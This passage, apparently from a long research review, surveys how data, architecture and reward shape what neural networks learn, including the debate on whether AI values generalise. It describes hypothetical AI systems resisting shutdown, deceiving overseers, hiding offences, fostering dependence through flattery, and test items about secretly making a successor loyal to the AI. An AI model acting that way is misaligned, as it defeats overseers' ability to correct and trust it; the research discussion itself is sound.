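Four much larger commercial models (Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna) did better but also reached a limit. All four did well when updates only set variables to fixed values. On problems with swaps or changes to the old value, they fell to chance when the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The models differ in data, size and training, so this does not show that architecture caused the failures.

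It is also unclear how often such long chains of dependent changes occur outside artificial tests. The StateBench paper took short Python functions from a benchmark of code understanding and counted the steps at which changing a value could affect the final result. In many functions, as in the hardest StateBench problems, a change at almost any step could affect it. But these functions involve far fewer than 64,000 updates, and the paper leaves open how much this kind of tracking contributes to the differences between architectures in ordinary use.

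### Same data, same architecture, different seed

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same data to decide whether one sentence follows from another. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) explains that all 100 runs started from the same pretrained weights. They differed only in the starting weights of the small final layer that gives the answer and in the random grouping of the training examples.

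On ordinary test sentences, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues also tested them on sentence pairs in which the subject and object swap places. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor," although both sentences contain the same words. On these pairs, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

The models seem to have learned different rules. According to the 2023 paper, some used grammar, while others mainly compared the words in the two sentences and ignored their order. Juneja and colleagues (2022), cited in the same paper, found that the two groups occupy separate basins, or low regions, of the loss. Gradually changing the weights of a model in one group to match those of a model in the other would mean passing through models with higher loss. Further training that only lowers the loss would therefore tend to leave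 a model with the rule it already has.

Small differences in ordinary accuracy are much less informative, because some come from luck with the test questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on another language task. The smaller model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points across runs, but the paper estimates that this would be only 0.21 with unlimited test questions. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its variation reflected real differences between the trained models. A gap from 0% to 66.2% is far too wide to come from luck with the test questions.

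Researchers call a training process underspecified when it can produce models that do equally well on the usual test but differ in other ways (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). As with the cows on grass, held-back examples cannot show which rule a model learned. Picking the one with the best ordinary score from 100 models would not help, because the scores barely differ. A developer would need a test on which the possible rules give different answers.

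Underspecification also affects comparisons between architectures. Delétang and colleagues reported the best of ten seeds because they wanted to know whether an architecture could learn a task at all. The transformer's best score for sorting was 91.9%, but its average over the seeds was 35.7%. When the task was to fill in one missing symbol of a repeated string, the Tape-RNN scored 100% at best and 66.1% on average. A comparison with one run per architecture could easily have produced a different ranking.

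McCoy and colleagues suggested that reducing such variation may require models with stronger inductive biases, so that fewer rules are equally likely to be learned. The other remedy is to add training examples that rule out the unwanted rule. Experiments on grammar show that this can be effective.

### Grammar from data or from architecture

English speakers turn a statement into a question by moving a verb to the front. "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A network could learn either of two rules that produce this question. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, such as *does*. The hierarchical rule, which is correct in English, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules produce different questions from "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." The hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't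 sing move?", and the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis kept the architecture and the training objective fixed and changed the data. They note that earlier work, including a 2020 paper by McCoy, Frank and Linzen, had attributed the choice of the hierarchical rule to those two factors. All the networks in the 2024 study were small transformers trained on questions for which the two rules agree. Some training sets also included statements that the network only had to repeat.

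The result depended on these statements. In some, a clause interrupts the main sentence, as "who doesn't sing" does above. Linguists call this centre embedding. In others, every additional clause comes at the end. Qin and colleagues trained networks with 50 random seeds on each kind of training set. When the training set had no centre-embedded statements, none of the 50 networks learned the hierarchical rule. When all the statements to be repeated were centre-embedded, most of the networks learned it. Every network scored 100% on new questions of the familiar kind, so ordinary testing would have shown no difference.

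The statements gave no information about how to form a question. Qin and colleagues think the statements helped because, to predict the next word in a centre-embedded sentence, the network has to keep track of the main subject while it processes another clause with its own verb. If extra clauses come only at the end, a verb's subject is usually close by, and the network can rely on nearby words. A network that has learned to keep track of the main subject for one task can then do so for the other.

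They found a similar effect when networks had to change verbs from the past to the present tense. The correct form depends on the subject, as in "My zebra behind the peacocks smiles", but a network could instead match the verb to the nearest noun and write "smile". When centre-embedded sentences made up 5% of the training data, most networks used the nearest noun on sentences like this one. As the share rose towards 50%, most learned to use the subject.

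When the training data was mixed, the results again depended on the random seed. With about 10% of the statements having their extra clauses at the end and the rest centre-embedded, some networks settled on the hierarchical rule and scored close to 100% on the unfamiliar questions, while others settled on the linear rule and scored close to 0%. Still others kept switching between the rules during training, although their accuracy on familiar questions stayed steady. When the training data contained very few different sentence structures, networks memorised individual patterns and did not learn either rule reliably.

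This is strong evidence that data can decide which rule a transformer learns, at least in an artificial language with a vocabulary of 72 words. Qin and colleagues did not vary the architecture, so the result does not show that architecture is unimportant. A network with the tree-like structure of sentences built in might prefer the hierarchical rule without any centre-embedded examples. The transformer can learn that rule only if its training data contain sentences that make the rule useful.

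## From 2022: the argument that values are learned from data too

In the grammar experiments, a network could form every training question correctly with either of two rules. A network that learns to act can likewise do well in training with either of two goals, then pursue the wrong one in a new situation. AI safety researchers call a system aligned if it tries to do what people want. Its capabilities are what it is able to do, such as write a program or plan an experiment. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether alignment or capabilities carry over better to unfamiliar situations, and whether developers can determine a system's values through its training data.

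### Why goals might not carry over

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. In *AGI ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) gave 43 reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, to be lethal. One reason is that training corrects wrong beliefs, because they lead to failed predictions, but may not correct a wrong goal that leads to the right behaviour in every case the developers try. Yudkowsky also thinks that general intelligence has a simple core, and that this is why people could reach the Moon with brains that evolved for other purposes. He sees no such core for alignment, and concludes that capabilities will generalise further than alignment.

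Nate Soares develops the same idea in *A central AI alignment problem*. He argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because the same logic underlies them all. Arithmetic, for example, works the same way for someone who shares apples fairly and someone who keeps them all. What a system uses its thinking for is therefore a "free parameter", and nothing comparable pulls the system towards the goals its developers intended.

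Soares expects AI eventually to take a "sharp left turn", becoming very capable in areas far from its training while its good behaviour breaks down. Suppose developers have trained a system to let them switch it off. Whatever its goal, the system will usually achieve more if it keeps running. Once it can work this out, it has a reason to resist being switched off, and it may stop behaving as it was trained to.

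His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, partly by making food and sex pleasant. Once people could reason about reproduction, they still ate and had sex for pleasure rather than to have descendants, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without conceiving.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects this comparison. Genes set up a brain, but the brain then learns from experience throughout life. Ancient and modern people are therefore like two networks trained from scratch on different data, rather than one network trained on old data and then used on new data. This makes the invention of condoms poor evidence about how a trained network will behave on unfamiliar inputs.

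Pope attributes the sudden growth of human abilities to culture. If a brain makes two small learning updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. In most animals, nearly all of that learning is lost when the individual dies. Even if culture passes on only 1/10,000 of what people learn, knowledge accumulates about 100,000 times faster than genetic change. AI developers already use most of their computation to train a single large model, so Pope sees no similar reserve of lost learning that they could suddenly start using.

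He does think AI could advance quickly in other ways, for instance by doing AI research, but he expects alignment methods to keep working. He lists eight alignment methods and eleven recent advances in capabilities, and predicts that none of the 88 combinations would fail badly. He recommends that researchers test these combinations. Critics reply that Soares was worried about much larger advances than these eleven.

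Pope's objection seriously weakens the evidence from evolution, but it does not refute the argument about a free parameter, which does not depend on human evolution.

### An argument from the bitter lesson to values

Scott Viteri connected values with Sutton's essay in *Nature < Nurture for AIs*. He imagines an AI that has something like a human childhood, with a loving family and other children to play with. He thinks this upbringing would matter more than the AI's transistors, transformer architecture or use of gradient descent, whereas many alignment researchers would expect its mind to be alien anyway. By upbringing he means the training procedure as well as the training data, so his claim is not about data alone.

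According to a 2024 version of the argument, 80 to 90% of human values, or possibly more, come from data, so the bitter lesson holds for values too. The figure is one person's estimate, not a measurement. This version is weaker than James Betker's claim that the dataset determines everything about a model's behaviour.

The full argument has five premises:

1. Training data influence a model's skills much more than its architecture does.
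2. People learn most of their values from experience.
3. Values depend on the same factors as skills, so data matter most for both.
4. Human writing contains enough information for a model to learn what people value.
5. A model that has learned what people value will act on it, even in unfamiliar situations.

If all five are true, developers can give an AI system good values by choosing its training data well.

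### From skills to values

For the designs now in common use, experiments on language models largely support the claim that a model's skills depend more on its data than on its architecture. Viteri goes further and expects GPT-3 and a recurrent network to behave much the same once they reach the same loss. That is probably too strong, because Mamba and Pythia had similar losses but differed greatly in how well they could find a phone number in a long list.

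But being unable to find a phone number does not give a model different values. Architecture could therefore matter for some skills and hardly at all for values, which is Pope's view. He calls architecture choices "values neutral" in a way that data choices are not, and expects that switching optimisers would have very little effect on how nice a language model is. He gives no experiment to support this.

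There is some direct evidence that data can affect values. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on documents they had trained on earlier. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, however, the effect of such documents faded on tests less like the training data. Chance may also lead networks to different goals, just as the 100 BERT models learned different rules from the same data with the same architecture.

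### How much of their values people learn

Alex Turner, who developed a theory of human values with Pope, argued in July 2022 that genes cannot specify most values directly. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, he compares the genome with a developer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will probably learn a concept of a tree, but the developer cannot know before training which weights will represent it, and so cannot write a program in advance that reads the AI's estimate of how many trees there are. Likewise, genes cannot specify a circuit that detects thoughts about death and triggers fear, because they contain no information about where in the brain those thoughts will form.

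Genes can use signals with predictable locations, such as those from the eye. For example, they could encode a simple detector for cute faces that triggers a feeling of reward. Turner concludes that innate circuitry is fairly simple and that most values develop from it through learning.

One objection is that the concept of a person might form in roughly the same part of every brain, where an innate circuit could find it. Turner replies that people born blind care about others too, even though their brains develop a very different layout. He most recently put the chance that genes have direct access to several such concepts at about 3%.

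A commenter on Turner's essay supports him with research from the 1960s on an optical illusion that makes two equal lines look unequal. Segall and colleagues tested people from 16 societies. American undergraduates judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers in the Kalahari hardly experienced the illusion at all. The researchers suggested that growing up among buildings with square corners might produce it. If experience shapes even basic vision, it may well shape values too, though the researchers did not test that.

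Other commenters think Turner underestimates what genes can do. Organisms without brains regulate their bodies, look for food and avoid danger. When brains evolved, genes could connect them to these older systems through internal signals such as hunger, without having to find the concept of food. This argument made Turner less certain, but he did not see how it would explain something like love of family.

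Another suggestion is that a crude innate detector works early in life, just long enough to select the right learned concept. In imprinting, for example, a gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees, normally its mother, and learns to recognise her in detail. The method can fail, as when a gosling imprints on a person. If many human values develop like this, people learn the details, but genes still strongly influence which values they acquire.

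*The heritability of human values* criticises Turner and Pope's theory on the basis of behaviour genetics, which compares twins and other relatives to estimate how strongly differences among people are associated with differences in their genes. Heritable differences in values would not by themselves refute the theory, because genes might affect values through learning. For example, genes might make company more rewarding for some people than for others, and people could then learn different values as a result.

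Lewontin's objection to dividing variation among causes applies to heritability and also to the estimate that 80 to 90% of human values comes from data. If everyone had the same upbringing, any differences in their values would be due to genes and chance, even if nobody could acquire values without an upbringing. A single percentage therefore has no clear meaning unless someone specifies the range of brains and lives being compared.

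A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guesses that innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code to describe, while everything an adult likes or wants would take millions or billions. People have only about 25,000 genes but roughly 100 trillion connections between brain cells, so most of the detail must come from somewhere other than the genes. However, a short instruction can have large effects, as a simple change to AlphaZero shows.

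Viteri has another reason to expect humanlike values in AI, which has little to do with training data. He imagines octopuses that invent transformers, for which they would first need factories, computers and worldwide trade, and therefore cooperation on an enormous scale. Viteri thinks they would have developed reasonably human values by then, because values that prevent cooperation would have held them back. He admits that a civilisation could cooperate well in order to make paperclips, and he leaves the link between cooperation and human values for later work. If he is right about the octopuses, very different upbringings can lead to similar values, so data matters less. He also expects AI to become dangerous before such pressures have had time to shape its values.

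### The reward function as a third factor

AlphaZero's reward in chess is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It learns detailed preferences among positions from this short rule and a great many games. If a programmer swaps the +1 and the −1 and trains it again with the same network, starting weights and rules of chess, it will learn to lose as skilfully as it previously learned to win.

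The reward function therefore affects what a system pursues, separately from its architecture. Most of the comparisons between data and architecture could not show this effect because they did not vary the objective. In *LLMs on the Line*, for example, every model learned to predict the next token. Fang and colleagues compared several objectives for image models and found that they mattered little for robustness, but all of those objectives encouraged a network to represent images usefully, and none rewarded it for being wrong. Evidence that data matter more than architecture therefore does not show that they also matter more than the objective.

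The line between data and reward is not always clear. If AlphaZero's reward were reversed, it would play different training games and so learn from different data. With a fixed collection of games labeled by result, reversing the reward would be the same as changing the labels. But even if the reward counts as data, someone still has to choose it, however many games are collected.

People who think data determine values have answered that a complete reversal is an extreme case, and that brains and similar AI systems would tolerate smaller changes. They also argue that nobody needs to write the reward function by hand. A system could learn it from labelled examples, perhaps with the same algorithm it uses to learn skills, and developers would then control its values by choosing those examples. They think the examples should come early in training, before the system can deceive anyone.

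This is already partly true of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward is therefore determined by data. But for mathematics and programming, developers can use a program that checks the answer, so the reward is a rule they wrote.

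Critics also object that a reward function, including a learned one, scores what a system does, not why it does it. If developers reward a system for confessing to bad intentions, it will learn to confess whether or not it has any. If they reward only confessions backed by proof, it may learn to commit small offences it can prove and hide larger ones.

It remains unclear how much a moderate error in the reward would change a system's values. Developers are unlikely to reverse a reward by accident, but raters may easily prefer an agreeable answer to a sincere one. The AlphaZero example does not show what an error of that size would do, and the claim that brains tolerate such errors is not based on measurement either.

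### Knowing what people value and acting on it

The least controversial part of the argument is that text contains a lot of information about human values. People write constantly about what is fair, kind or cruel, and a model has to represent some of this to predict their writing well. As a result, language models can answer many moral questions.

Soares said in 2022 that he would not find such answers reassuring. A system could learn what people think about moral questions the same way it learns chemistry, as a set of facts. A con artist may understand a victim's values very well without sharing them. A model trained on human writing has to predict the words of both cruel and kind people, so the training text does not by itself determine whose values the model will act on.

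Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, argued against Soares's view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He started from a remark in a paper on RLHF that reward models usually generalise better than the models they train. He thinks that judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about, and that the ability to judge outcomes will therefore generalise further.

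Mathematics has many examples of this difference. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, while finding the factors of 8,051 takes much longer. A person can also recognise a good holiday without being able to organise one. Millidge also points out that young children know what they want well before they can get it. He writes that most human problems come from not knowing what one wants or being unable to achieve it, and few from mistaking a bad situation for a good one.

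He gives two more reasons from machine learning. A reward model is often just a small addition to a large language model, sometimes a single layer, so judging values seems to take little extra training. A reward model can also give a low score when it is uncertain, while a system acting in an uncertain world needs to weigh its uncertainty correctly.

The small size of reward models is good evidence that language models already represent much of what people value. It is weaker evidence that judgement generalises further than capabilities, because the added layer relies on how the underlying language model represents a situation. If that model represents a new situation wrongly, the reward model will probably score it wrongly too. The comparison with arithmetic is also imperfect, because there is no exact test for a good outcome as there is for a multiplication.

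Millidge cited the general struggles of AI agents as evidence that acting is harder than judging. Agents have become much more capable since 2024, so this evidence is now weaker.

Millidge also recognises that a reward model can fail when another model searches without restraint for ways to score well on it, especially when the reward model is much weaker than the model it scores. This can happen even if the reward model is almost always right about ordinary plans. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is harmful but gets the top score. A system that proposes one plan at random has a 0.1% chance of proposing such a plan. If it instead generates 1,000 plans and picks the one with the highest score, the chance that at least one harmful plan has received the top score is about 63%.

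Millidge and Soares are partly discussing different things. Millidge mainly argues that AI will understand and judge values well in new situations. Soares can accept this and still doubt that the judgement will control what a system does. Millidge writes that he does not fully understand how developers would instil values in a system that acts from both learned habit and explicit plans.

### When training prefers a simpler solution

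In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) agree that developers align models mainly by shaping their training data, and they count RLHF and most other common methods as ways of doing this. But they argue that a model can end up with the wrong values even if its training data specify the right ones perfectly.

Their argument uses singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. The theory describes Bayesian learning, in which every possible setting of the weights has a probability that changes as examples arrive. For a solution and the similar settings around it, the theory gives an approximate score after *n* examples:

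score = *nL* + λ ln *n*

*L* is the solution's average loss, and λ measures its complexity. Solutions with lower scores are more probable. A solution has a low λ if its weights can change in many directions without much effect on the loss. Such a solution lies in a broad basin, which takes up more of the space of possible weights than a narrow one.

To illustrate how the preference changes, suppose the intended values have a loss of 0.50 and a complexity of 60, while a simpler but wrong solution has a complexity of 10. The wrong solution makes one more mistake in every 100 examples, and each mistake adds 1 to the loss, so its average loss is 0.51.

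| Number of examples | Score of the intended values | Score of the simpler solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 914 | 579 |
| 100,000 | 50,691 | 51,115 |

With 1,000 examples, the learner prefers the simpler solution, although it is less accurate. It switches to the more accurate one at about 54,500 examples, because the number of examples, *n*, grows much faster than ln *n*. If the simpler solution made its additional mistake only once in every 1,000 examples, the switch would come at about 671,000. Marty and colleagues described a similar switch when they treated learning as compression.

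Developers could make the change happen sooner by adding more cases in which the two solutions behave differently, but they need to know which wrong solution the model might learn. That is easy with cows on grass, but it may be much harder with human values, which include many exceptions and fine distinctions. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also warn that developers often shrink a finished model to run on a phone or a robot. Shrinking trades some accuracy for simplicity, so it could favour the simpler solution again.

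Gradient descent is not Bayesian learning, and it may not find the solution the formula favours. The evidence that it behaves similarly comes from experiments. In one, Carroll and colleagues trained transformers on small statistical problems, and the networks first approached a simple solution and later moved to a more complex one, as the theory suggests. In that case, however, the simple solution generalised, while the complex one had memorised the training problems.

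A preference for simplicity can therefore help or harm alignment. It is harmful if human values are complex and some bad substitute is simple. Millidge believes that values are fairly simple to compute, which would make the danger smaller. Nobody has measured λ for human values, so the theory does not settle whether he is right.

In reinforcement learning, a model's actions affect which examples it encounters next, so a developer cannot fix the whole training distribution in advance. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept that any theory of how data shape values will have to account for this.

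### Mistakes that correct themselves

In 2026, people on Soares's side of the dispute gave a more detailed reason why values might be less robust than skills. Suppose a model learns, through an accident in the training data, that answers to logarithm problems usually begin with a 2. If it uses this rule to design a bridge and a simulation of the bridge fails, it can find the error and recalculate. It has a reason to do so under almost any goal, because wrong answers would get in the way.

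Suppose raters gave higher scores to flattering answers, and the model learned to be kind but also to make people dependent on it. The model might notice this tendency, but no simulation would fail because of it. Whether the model tries to change depends on what it already values. It might decide to stop flattering people, or that kindness was the mistake.

The same argument applies during training. If a developer means to train a model on weather records but accidentally uses the Spanish Wikipedia, the model will not learn much about the weather, but it will probably still become more knowledgeable. Many kinds of training improve general abilities even when something goes wrong. But when training meant to teach kindness goes wrong, it has no similar tendency to make the model kind.

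This is a good reason to expect a difference, but the difference is not absolute. Skills correct themselves only when failure is visible and the model can do better. The transformers that failed at parity on long strings, for example, received no sign that their answers were wrong. Developers can also correct values from outside if they notice the flattery and retrain the model. The argument is therefore strongest for systems that act without supervision, or that behave well only while someone is checking.

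A model could in principle value having the values its developers intended, and would then have a reason to correct its own mistakes. But developers would first have to train it to have that value, and that training could go wrong too.

### Behaviour that nobody can check

Some researchers object to alignment plans that rely on unexplained generalisation out of distribution. In RLHF, for example, people reward answers they can check, then hope that the model will also behave well when they cannot check. Another example is training one network to explain another's internal representations. Developers can train the explaining network only on questions whose answers they can verify, but they want to use it where they cannot verify the answers. These researchers would prefer plans that avoid relying on such generalisation, or at least test it thoroughly.

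This demand is reasonable, but it is easy to take too far. Forecasts of dangerous capabilities often rely on unexplained generalisation as well. Someone who rejected every plan that relies on such generalisation might also have concluded that neural networks could not work, yet they regularly do well on inputs that were not in their training data.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that people can still understand what current models do by reviewing it directly, though another model's help is sometimes useful for long transcripts. The essay describes inner alignment as ensuring that models behave well for the right reasons, so that they also behave well in situations nobody can check. By this account, the good behaviour of current models is limited evidence about the harder problem of ensuring good behaviour in those situations.

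*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* is more hopeful. It allows that current systems may behave well because of "a complex tangle of strange alien drives", and suggests that similar drives could produce equally good behaviour in more powerful systems. Image classifiers make some mistakes that people would not, but can still be reliable enough for their purpose.

The comparison with image classifiers also suggests a limit to learning values from data. CLIP did well on sketches largely because its training images included many sketches. Developers can likewise include examples of good behaviour in many kinds of situation, but they cannot collect real examples from situations that will arise only once AI systems are much more powerful. They would have to invent those examples or rely on what the system learns from more ordinary ones.

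## From 2022: choosing training data so that intended values carry over

Good examples can teach an AI system the intended values only if other values would have led to different behaviour in at least some of those examples. Researchers can study this problem in video games, where they know the exact reward and can move it around to see which goal a system has learned.

### Running right instead of getting the coin

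In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun. The agent starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. A program generates the levels, so memorising one route does not help. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When they moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

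This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The reward function was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every training level, so the agent's inductive bias determined which goal it learned. Chance apparently played little part, because Langosco and colleagues got the same behaviour with several random seeds.

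To define the failure precisely, the researchers compare two explanations of an agent's path, one in which it pursues some goal and one in which it follows a fixed policy that serves no goal. If the first explanation makes the path more probable but the agent still earns little reward, the goal has misgeneralised. In a small grid world, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent returning to the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for an agent that got stuck when it started from a new square. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for CoinRun the researchers had to judge the goal from the agent's behaviour.

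An agent's success rate can overstate how often it pursues the intended goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but it probably ran into most of those coins by accident, because a baseline agent got the coin in 55.50%.

More varied training levels largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. If an agent that ignores the coin still runs into it on 55% of those levels, it would miss about one coin per 100 training levels and lose about 1% of the reward. Even such a small difference can apparently change which goal an agent learns. The coin also does not have to appear everywhere in training. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level also learned to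 find them in the rest of it.

Another game needed more variety in its training data. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

In a third game, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. The researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went for the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

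Two parts of one agent can learn different goals from the same experience. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the actor steered the agent through it 114 times out of 114, away from the place the critic rated best. Examining only the critic would therefore have led to a wrong prediction of the agent's behavior.

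### What reward models learn from comparisons

The ambiguity in the coin example also arises when people compare language models' answers. A reward model trained on these comparisons might learn to recognise answers that follow the instruction, or answers that a knowledgeable and agreeable person would write. In most training examples, the same answers fit both descriptions.

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, tested how reward models handle instructions unlike those in their training. They fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-30B to choose which of two responses better followed an instruction, training on one kind of instruction and testing on another, for 69 such pairs. In one of the stronger results, a model trained on Python programming tasks chose the better answer to questions about US history 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

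The model did much worse on tests designed to separate following instructions from similar behaviour. In a simplified example, the prompt is to name an animal that barks without answering in capital letters, but it includes a statement that an answer in capitals would earn $100. Reward models often preferred the answer in capitals. They also tended to prefer correct answers when the instruction was explicitly to give an incorrect one.

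Clymer and colleagues compared the reward model with a cruder rule that picks whichever response the original language model assigns a higher probability. Across the tests, the reward model made the same choice as this rule 70% of the time but chose the response that followed the instruction only 66% of the time. They suggest that fine-tuning more easily picks up features common in the pretraining text, such as a helpful tone, though they consider their evidence for this weak.

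They then selected 15 of the 69 pairs as a benchmark, partly because ordinary fine-tuning failed on them, so the results do not show how often reward models fail in general. The best of seven methods finds a direction in the model's internal vectors that separates good responses from bad ones. It was still close to guessing, or worse, on six of the 15 pairs. It did better than ordinary fine-tuning on unfamiliar kinds of instruction, but worse when training and testing used the same kind, scoring 86% against 94%. As with the BERT models, accuracy on the kind of data used in training did not reliably show which rule a model had learned.

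These results partly support Millidge's view that judgement generalises well, since a model that had learned to judge computer code could also judge answers about history. But the models did not reliably carry over the judgement that the developers wanted. Among models of up to 30 billion parameters, larger ones did better on unfamiliar subjects but not, on average, on the tests designed to expose a wrong rule.

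### Changing the pretraining text

If a fine-tuned model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, developers could try to change the pretraining text. In terms of the coin example, the model's bias toward one goal over the other would then come partly from data.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tried this with 124-million-parameter models trained on 3.3 billion tokens of text. In one experiment, they used a classifier to rate how offensive each sentence was and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it based on the rating. The model still learned from the offensive sentences, but it also learned to associate them with the "bad" marker. The researchers then had the model generate text starting from the "good" marker. The average offensiveness of the output, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011.

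Korbak and colleagues ran similar experiments on leaked personal information and on the style of computer code. Removing the bad text altogether also worked well, but in these two experiments it reduced general ability more than any other method.

Starting late was also less effective. A model trained with feedback markers throughout scored 0.0013 for leaking personal information, while one trained with them only in the second half scored 0.0018. But the first model was also trained on twice as much text with feedback, so its advantage may have come from the amount rather than the timing. The same automatic tools also labelled the training text and scored the output, so a model could do well by avoiding whatever those tools detect.

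Offensive language is very different from values, and developers nearly always train a model further after pretraining. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied whether the effects of safer pretraining text last through further training. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of text, then fine-tuned them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. After this, all the models refused almost every harmful request. The researchers then fine-tuned them again on school mathematics problems, which are harmless but can weaken earlier safety training. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests afterwards.

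| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered (%) |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8 |
| Only text rated completely safe | 43.8 |
| Safe text and rewritten versions of harmful text | 33.6 |
| The same, with examples of refusals | 25.1 |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0 |

Using only safe text made the models slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never read about harmful subjects cannot learn how to respond to them. Their rewritten texts covered these subjects with more context. For example, a web page that showed a postcard of a lynching with a short caption became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The moral education texts explained why particular requests were harmful. Each of the last three rows adds text to the row above, so some of the improvement may come from the amount of safety text rather than its content.

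In a further version, Maini and colleagues put a warning tag at random points in harmful pretraining text. As the model wrote an answer, a search procedure repeatedly discarded the half of the continuations most likely to lead to the tag. This lowered the figure to 8.4%, but this version changed how the model generated text as well as its training data. When the researchers introduced the tags only in fine-tuning, the figure was about 30%.

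The best time to start such measures is unclear. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same text sources and varied only the starting point. With ordinary text generation, models were often most robust when the measures began after 20% to 60% of the pretraining tokens, most clearly after harmless fine-tuning. Starting at the beginning of pretraining worked better when the generation method also steered the model towards safe answers.

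### Stories about AI in the training text

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether models learn how an AI should behave from text about AI in their training data. Web text contains many stories and articles about machines that deceive people or seize power, and a model trained on it might behave like those machines when told that it is an AI assistant.

The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens. One used ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, replacing about 9% of the pretraining documents. For the other two, they kept the ordinary text and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total. One model's synthetic documents described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's described AI systems that considered behaving badly but chose to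 behave well.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a choice between two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own goals. Another model wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and similar sources, and the synthetic documents covered situations like those in these questions. The rest came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents for them. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any fine-tuning.

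| Pretraining text | Article questions (%) | Textbook questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

This was a controlled intervention on the text about AI. There was only one training run of each kind, but a drop from 45% to 9% is probably too large to be due to the random seed. Adding good examples also helped much more than removing bad ones.

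It is harder to judge how far the lesson carries over. On average, the researchers wrote about 2,800 documents of each kind for every article question, so training had in effect prepared the models for that part of the test. The textbook questions are a better check, but they have the same format and cover the same kinds of risk. A model that chooses the better of two described actions might still behave differently when it has to work out its own options over a long task.

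Much of the effect survived further training. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 2 million conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 34% of the time, and the one trained on the good stories chose it 9% of the time. Surprisingly, the model trained on bad stories now chose it less often than the one trained on ordinary text, possibly because a model that represents bad behaviour more clearly is easier to train out of it.

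Developers may not need to start from scratch to use this method. When Tice and colleagues added the good stories only in the last 1% of pretraining, using about a tenth as many, the fine-tuned model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the stories were added throughout pretraining. Both methods slightly lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability, from 49% to between 45% and 47%.

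The fine-tuning in this experiment was simpler than what large developers use. It did not include reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and most of its safety examples concerned toxic or dangerous requests rather than deception or the pursuit of power. More extensive training against deception and power-seeking might reduce the advantage of the good stories.

### Training on reasons as well as actions

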